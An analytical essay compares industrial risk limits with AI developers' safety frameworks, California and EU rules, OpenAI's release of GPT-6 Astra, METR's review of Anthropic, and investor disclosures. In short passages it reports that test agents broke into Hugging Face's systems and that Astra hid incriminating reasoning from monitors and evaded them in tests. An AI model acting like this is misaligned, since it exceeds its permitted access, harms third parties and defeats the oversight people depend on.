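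The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has safety goals that limit the risk from a nuclear power plant relative to the risks people already face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If 5 people in 10,000 die in accidents each year, the first goal allows about 1 death per 2 million people a year. The goals are in a policy statement, not a regulation, but they have influenced later rules.

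The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, sets separate limits on the risk to each person and to the public as a whole. Under rules that took effect in 2021, no member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of death or serious injury from a launch. The expected number of such casualties among the public may not exceed 0.0001 per launch. The individual limit is ten times higher for people with essential jobs at neighbouring launch sites.

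| Regulator | People exposed through their work | Public | Measured as |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Death, per year |
| NRC | – | About 1 in 2,000,000 | Prompt death, per year |
| FAA | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Death or serious injury, per launch |

The figures aren't directly comparable. The British limit is the highest risk that may be tolerable, and companies must reduce the risk further where they reasonably can, while the American nuclear figure is a goal. But the British and rocket-launch limits are both ten times stricter for the public than for workers. Simply adding up expected deaths would not make that distinction.

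### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies. Under Policy B, this risk is 100 times the British limit for the public. Under Policy C, it is one in a million, which is on the edge of the broadly acceptable region, although just as many people die as under Policy B.

A limit on total risk closes that gap. If a million people each faced the highest individual risk the FAA allows, we would expect one casualty per launch. The FAA's collective limit is 10,000 times lower, so the average risk per person in that crowd could be no more than 1 in 10 billion. Policy C, with ten expected deaths, would exceed the collective limit 100,000 times over.

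Regulators also worry about how many people die at once, which they call societal risk. For example, the two plants below have the same expected number of deaths.

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 1 | 1 in 100 | None |
| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
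| Expected deaths per year | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Yearly chance of at least 50 deaths in one accident | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 3,300 |

Under Britain's guideline, a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable. Plant 1 meets that guideline and plant 2 does not.

Engineers plot frequency against deaths on a curve that shows the yearly chance of an accident killing at least a given number of people. For plant 1, the chance is 1.11% for at least one death, 0.11% for at least ten and 0.01% for at least 100. A regulator can draw a sloping line on the same graph and require the whole curve to stay below it. If the line falls tenfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, the maximum chance allowed for an accident that kills at least 100 people is a tenth of that for one that kills at least ten. A steeper line sets stricter limits on large accidents relative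 to small ones.

### Why the limits are hard to apply to AI

Regulators know roughly whom to protect from a power plant or a rocket, because the plant has neighbours and the rocket has a flight path. The risk from a frontier model isn't confined to an area in this way, since a fraudster can use the model against anyone with a telephone. Developers can't estimate an individual's risk without knowing how many people attackers will target and how they will choose them.

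The probabilities are much less certain too. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times, but people who misuse AI look for ways around safeguards, and each new model changes what they can achieve. Hansson warns that a precise probability from an expert may hide the larger danger that the expert is wrong. That warning applies especially to rare disasters. If we extended the British guideline so that the permitted frequency fell tenfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, an event that killed a million people would have to be rarer than once in 100 million years, which no developer could prove by testing a model for a few weeks.

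A regulator also could not easily check afterwards whether AI had caused extra deaths. Hansson estimates that population studies can reliably detect an extra cause of death only if it raises the existing rate by about 10%. In a country of 10 million people with 500 murders a year, chance alone would typically move the total by about 22, so ten more killings because of AI would be undetectable in the statistics. Investigators can still link individual cases to AI when they find the attacker's conversations, as they did after Tumbler Ridge, but they are much less likely to do so when the planner used an open-weight model at home.

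Regulators would also have to choose whether to limit the risk from each release or the yearly total from the whole industry. The FAA limits the risk from each launch, but under a similar rule for AI, the risks from separate releases would add up quickly. If developers made 100 releases in a year and each gave the same person a one-in-a-million chance of death, her total risk would reach 1 in 10,000, the British limit for the public. A yearly limit for the whole industry would avoid this, but somebody would have to divide it among competing companies.

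Most recorded harm from generative AI isn't physical. The sexualised images that Grok made of women would not count towards limits on deaths and serious injuries. A limit on such images would need a different unit, such as the number of people depicted without their consent.

The American nuclear approach may be the easiest to adapt, because it compares a new danger with one that is already measured. For example, the AI-related losses that the FBI recorded in 2025 were more than 4% of the losses from all other internet crime, or over 40 times the share that the NRC would allow a power plant. The comparison is rough, since criminals would have stolen some of the money without AI. Applying such a limit to a single developer would require investigators to record which model the criminals used.

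## Do release decisions count people outside the user base?

Hansson's and Fletcher's conditions would require developers to promise bystanders a share of the gains or compensation for harm. Any such promises should appear in developers' frontier safety frameworks, their published rules for testing a model's dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to release it. Most of these rules apply only above a catastrophic-harm threshold, which a developer or a law sets as a number of deaths or a sum of money.

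### What five developers promise

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). Developers revise these documents often, so other versions may differ. Anthropic's policy, for example, went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. The first quotation in Anthropic's row comes from a risk report it published under the policy in February 2026.

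| Developer | Who is exposed? | Are they separate from users? | Does it cover smaller harms? | Whose benefits offset whose risk? | Whom does it consult? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "thousands of people" | No | No, it leaves them to the rest of its "safety stack" | Not stated | "subject-matter experts" |
| Anthropic | No group, only "particularly salient catastrophic risks" | No | No | Not stated | Outside reviewers, in some cases |
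| Google DeepMind | "overall public safety" | No | No, only "harm at severe scale" | Not stated | Outside experts and governments |
| Meta | "individuals or corporations" hit by large-scale fraud | No | No, only "large scale, devastating" harm | "benefits of that technology to society" | Outside experts |
| xAI | "people, property, or national security interests" | No | Perhaps, but its tests are about weapons and cyberattacks | Not stated | Outside experts |

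None of the five developers promises to compensate people its models harm. They sensibly consult people who understand the danger, but those people aren't necessarily the ones who face it. A virologist who can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon can't tell a developer whether a hospital's patients accept a higher risk of cyberattack.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closer to representing outsiders. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their job is to keep it to its mission of benefiting humanity. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised the trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But bystanders don't choose the trustees and can't remove them.

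Google's general AI principles go further on benefits than its safety framework does. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, committed to proceed only where the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks. This commitment compares total benefits with total risks, so it would permit policy B in the previous section, under which 1,000 people who gained nothing each faced a 1-in-100 chance of death, as long as enough other people gained.

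Some promises also depend on competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that blanket promise and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Even then, bystanders could be less protected from OpenAI's models because of another company's release.

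### What falls below OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability most closely only if the danger meets five criteria:

1. OpenAI can identify a plausible way for the harm to happen.
2. It can measure the capability that would cause it.
3. The harm would be severe in the sense above.
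4. The harm is new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
5. People would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself meet all five criteria. Fake nude photographs fail the third because they don't kill anyone or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A gradual loss of work for illustrators would probably fail the fifth, however many people it affected.

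OpenAI also removed persuasion, such as the use of AI to manipulate voters, from the 2025 version of its framework because it did not fit the criteria. In the incidents that Li and colleagues studied, political harm fell almost entirely on society rather than on users, so the people at risk are mostly outsiders. OpenAI still prohibits the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations, but it does so outside the framework.

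OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. That is a good reason for a separate procedure, since a team checking for bioweapons should not have to spend time on rude answers. But the separate procedure also has the most demanding steps, and the framework does not require them for a danger that might kill ten bystanders at a time. When a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, OpenAI's staff must write a report on the safeguards and the remaining risk, and a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders must judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

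### California's law and the EU's code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk and review that assessment when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

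The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer sets tiers of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do. It then tests the model and decides, with a margin for error, whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It may develop, sell or use the model only if every such risk is acceptable.

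The developer therefore can't ignore a risk it has found unacceptable, which makes the code stricter than SB 53. But the developer also proposes and justifies the tiers. The code has no equivalent of Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

| Question | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed? | "more than 50 people" | The public, through risks to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights" and society |
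| Are they separate from users? | No | No, though it suggests research on "vulnerable groups" |
| Does it cover smaller harms? | In some incident reports | In incident reports and, for some risks, before release |
| Whose benefits offset whose risk? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Does it require consultation or compensation? | No, but the public can report incidents | It suggests dialogue with "affected stakeholders" but doesn't provide compensation |

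Both sets of rules cover small harms more fully after a release than before it. SB 53 requires a developer to report, within 15 days, any loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. The EU code requires a developer to report a death linked to its model within ten days of learning of the link. These reports go to the authorities, not the public, so a victim's family may never see them.

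The EU code also covers more kinds of harm before a release, because harm to fundamental rights can count even if nobody dies. Its appendix on identifying risks mentions non-consensual intimate images. xAI had signed the chapter containing that appendix months before Grok began posting sexualised pictures of women, so signing did not prevent this kind of harm.

The next table applies the thresholds to four harms described earlier.

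| Harm | Size | "Severe harm" for OpenAI? | "Catastrophic risk" in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | 8 killed, 27 injured | No | No |
| Sexualised images of women made with Grok | At least 1.8 million in nine days | No | No |
| AI-related fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 | $893 million | No | No |
| Theft of Mexican taxpayer records | 195 million records | No | No |

The fraud losses come close to California's $1 billion threshold, but they were spread over about 22,000 complaints, and the threshold applies to a single incident. The Mexican theft would not have qualified even if it had cost billions, because a person was directing Claude and California counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

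Many small events can do as much harm as one large one. A hundred shootings a year like the one in Tumbler Ridge would leave 3,500 people dead or injured, yet none would count as a catastrophe under California's definition. OpenAI's definition is not limited to a single event, so the company could add the shootings together, but it has not said whether it would.

OpenAI's threshold is much higher than California's. An attack that killed 51 people would meet California's threshold, but if "thousands" means at least 2,000, it would have to kill about 40 times as many to meet OpenAI's. OpenAI therefore has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the legal requirements. It serves as the company's public summary under the EU code, and OpenAI (2026) presents it as also meeting California's law. The company keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for what it considers the most serious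 risks.

### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking ability, and OpenAI released it anyway. Before that decision, OpenAI's models had harmed a bystander.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved, and that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, Hugging Face was harmed because the tests lacked safeguards that those products already had. A release decision could not have protected Hugging Face, because the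 models were still being tested.

The 2025 framework had an instruction for a Critical model. OpenAI was to stop developing it until the company had specified safeguards strong enough for that level. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models got that far. What happened was less orderly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical abilities in Astra |
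| 18 August | OpenAI says it is preparing a new version of its framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and calls its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) was the first warning, published within a day of the company's conclusion. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the large run was on hold while OpenAI improved its safeguards. Smaller-scale work had continued under stricter controls. OpenAI therefore slowed down, and it published a warning it could have withheld.

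Outsiders had 27 days between the first warning and the release, and two of those days came after OpenAI confirmed the rating. Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because ordinary users did not get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. But a small clinic couldn't have done much with the warning in either 27 days or two.

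### Where bystanders appear in OpenAI's documents

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes three catastrophes that the safeguards should prevent:

- an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software
- the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
- a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars

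Nearly all the victims would be bystanders, such as people whose water supply fails or whose bank can't pay them. For each catastrophe, OpenAI examines how much Astra reduces the skill, time, money and effort an attacker needs. It also considers what Astra might do without a malicious user, including acting without permission against "a live third-party target", which is close to what happened to Hugging Face.

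That analysis is about the attacker. To find out who is exposed, OpenAI would also have to ask which hospitals and utilities run software that Astra can break, and which of them can't patch it quickly. OpenAI published no such estimate when it announced its decision. The announcement has a section headed "What this will mean for users", which warns that safety checks may interrupt their work. It has no similar section for people who don't use Astra, although an attack on a utility could cut off their water supply.

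Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed seven points about the release. Several describe measures that help outsiders, including better refusals of requests for help with fraud or a violent attack. But the only people it singles out for protection are users under 18.

OpenAI disclosed much of the remaining risk. In the system card, it warns that its monitoring system may miss some of Astra's unauthorised behaviour, and that harm can occur before the system intervenes. For certain requests from software developers, the system can raise an alarm but can't automatically pause the conversation. Astra is also better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating thoughts out of the written reasoning that the monitors read, and it sometimes evaded those monitors in tests where OpenAI told it to.

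OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It did not publish a probability or say how low the risk would have to be. When the FAA licenses a rocket launch, anyone can look up the highest risk the agency allows. Nobody outside OpenAI can look up such a limit for Astra.

OpenAI also made the decision internally. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside firms tested Astra but did not vote on its release. OpenAI followed broadly the same process for GPT-6.2 Astra and published *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

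### Don't the safeguards mainly protect outsiders?

Developers can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that the dangers they test for most carefully fall mainly on people who aren't users. When someone asks a model to help make a biological weapon, the user is the attacker, and the victims may never have heard of the model. OpenAI's framework describes users largely as people who might misuse the system. If the model refuses to help an attacker target a hospital, the refusal protects the patients equally well whether or not OpenAI has mentioned them.

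Users also bear some of the burden of that protection. OpenAI's checks can slow or stop legitimate work, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A company that cared only about its customers would have little reason to accept the disruption or the overhead.

Staged access goes further. OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. The system card shows how large the difference is:

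| Task | Completed with ordinary access | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a working attack to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack on a network | 7.4% | 76.9% |

An attacker with an ordinary account therefore gets much less help than an approved defender. These results come from OpenAI's own test tasks, and a determined attacker may get around the restrictions. But the results are strong evidence that OpenAI considered people outside its user base and gave up some usefulness to protect them.

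But the same restriction applies to the contractor who looks after a small clinic's computers. Unless OpenAI approves him, he will struggle to prove which flaws in the clinic's system are real, so he may spend his few hours there on the wrong ones. In November OpenAI introduced a specialised model for defenders, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and said it was expanding access for those it trusts. Staged access probably does more good than harm for bystanders as a whole, but whether it helps a particular clinic depends on whether anyone protecting that clinic is in the programme.

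The developers' answer is also much weaker for harm below the threshold. OpenAI tests how its models respond to people planning violence, and Astra did better than its predecessor. But in Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's software had flagged the account and its staff had read the conversations. The company's standard for calling the police was too high, and testing the model's answers could not have revealed that. Someone would have had to ask what the standard meant for the people a dangerous user might attack.

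### What METR found at Anthropic

An outside reviewer can check a developer's judgement without relying on its summary. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend.

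METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do that much damage. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims. Unlike good safeguards, this protection for bystanders will weaken as Anthropic makes its models more capable.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who read only the published report would therefore have formed too favourable an impression.

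The review shows why outside access is worth having, but METR was examining Anthropic's claim about the overall chance of a catastrophe. A reviewer could agree that this chance is low without asking who would be harmed, or whether smaller harms were repeatedly falling on the same people.

### What companies tell their investors

Frameworks contain promises about future decisions. What companies tell investors is evidence of which harms they already treat as their own problem. American companies that sell shares to the public must describe their important risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can be liable for misleading statements.

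Disclosure standards differ in whose interests they count. Under financial materiality, the American standard, a company must disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under impact materiality, it would also disclose serious risks to other people, even if they never cost the company anything. Suppose a company's chatbot gives bad medical advice to patients who are likely to sue, and its image generator produces humiliating images of women who can't find out which company made the generator. Both are risks to people, but only the first is clearly a risk to investors.

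Supporters of financial materiality argue that harm to others eventually reaches the company through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. *Whose Risks Count?*, by Simeon Allmendinger and colleagues, tests that argument for AI. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in at least one of them. For 1,901 incidents, a company had submitted the necessary filings before and after it.

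They then used a language model to sort the incidents and every passage about AI in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. A person who checked 100 incidents agreed closely with the model's labels. For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had already warned investors about that type of risk and whether it did so in its next filing.

| | Warned before the incident | Had not warned before |
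|---|---|---|
| Disclosed the risk afterwards | 845 | 99 |
| Did not disclose it afterwards | 7 | 950 |

Of the 1,901 incidents, 1,049 involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed beforehand. Only 99 of these led the company to add the risk, so half of all incidents (950) involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led to a change in the text that referred to the particular technology, product or harm involved.

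### Harm that costs the company nothing

The kind of harm made a large difference. A system failure here means that a system makes errors, breaks down or is attacked. Harms to society include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news and the concentration of power.

| Kind of harm | Incidents | Share whose type of risk the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 796 | 67% |
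| Harms to society | 169 | 2% |

Alphabet warned investors about the risk of incidents like the one in which its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, both before and after it happened. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet's filings included no matching risk before or after. The outlets lost readers and income, but it is hard to see how they could have made Alphabet pay.

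Disclosure also varied with who was harmed. Companies had failed to disclose the type of risk in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society. In 42% of fraud cases, the company had not warned investors that criminals could use its product for scams. Fraud victims usually bear the loss, partly because Section 230 protects platforms.

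Even when companies disclose a risk, they often describe it as a danger to themselves. In 245 of 383 disclosed incidents involving the safety and limitations of AI systems, the relevant passages named only the company as harmed, for example through fines or a damaged reputation.

Chance can't easily explain these results. The researchers calculate that if the companies had disclosed risks without regard to what went wrong, they would have warned in advance of 29% of the harms to society. They actually warned of 1%. The gap also appears within single companies. Microsoft, for example, had warned of 60% of its system failures and none of its harms to society.

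Disclosure has improved much more for other kinds of harm. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that demeaned groups of people, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then. For harms to society, it was still 96%. This suggests that companies can learn to describe harm to outsiders but have little reason to when nobody can hold them accountable for it.

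Better disclosure might reduce harm. *Whose Risks Count?* cites evidence that injuries at American mines fell after their operators had to include safety records in financial filings. The paper proposes that companies also disclose serious harm to other people, or that governments fine companies for it. Fines may work better, because a company can disclose a public danger accurately and still leave it in place.

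### Why the filings are only indirect evidence

The study doesn't show what companies considered before a release. A company may discuss a danger at length and leave it out of its filings because it is too small to affect investors. A company may also disclose a risk without protecting anyone from it. The matching was generous, since almost half of the valid matches the researchers checked relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. If they had required a closer match, the share of undisclosed incidents would have been higher than half.

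More seriously for our question, the study leaves out private companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, and Anthropic was also among the excluded companies most often involved. The results therefore apply better to companies such as Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft than to the developer that released Astra.

The sample also contains little malicious use, the harm that bystanders suffer most often. Malicious use made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, largely because the records often don't name the company whose system the attacker used. A company can't warn its investors about a particular fraud if nobody knows its model was involved.
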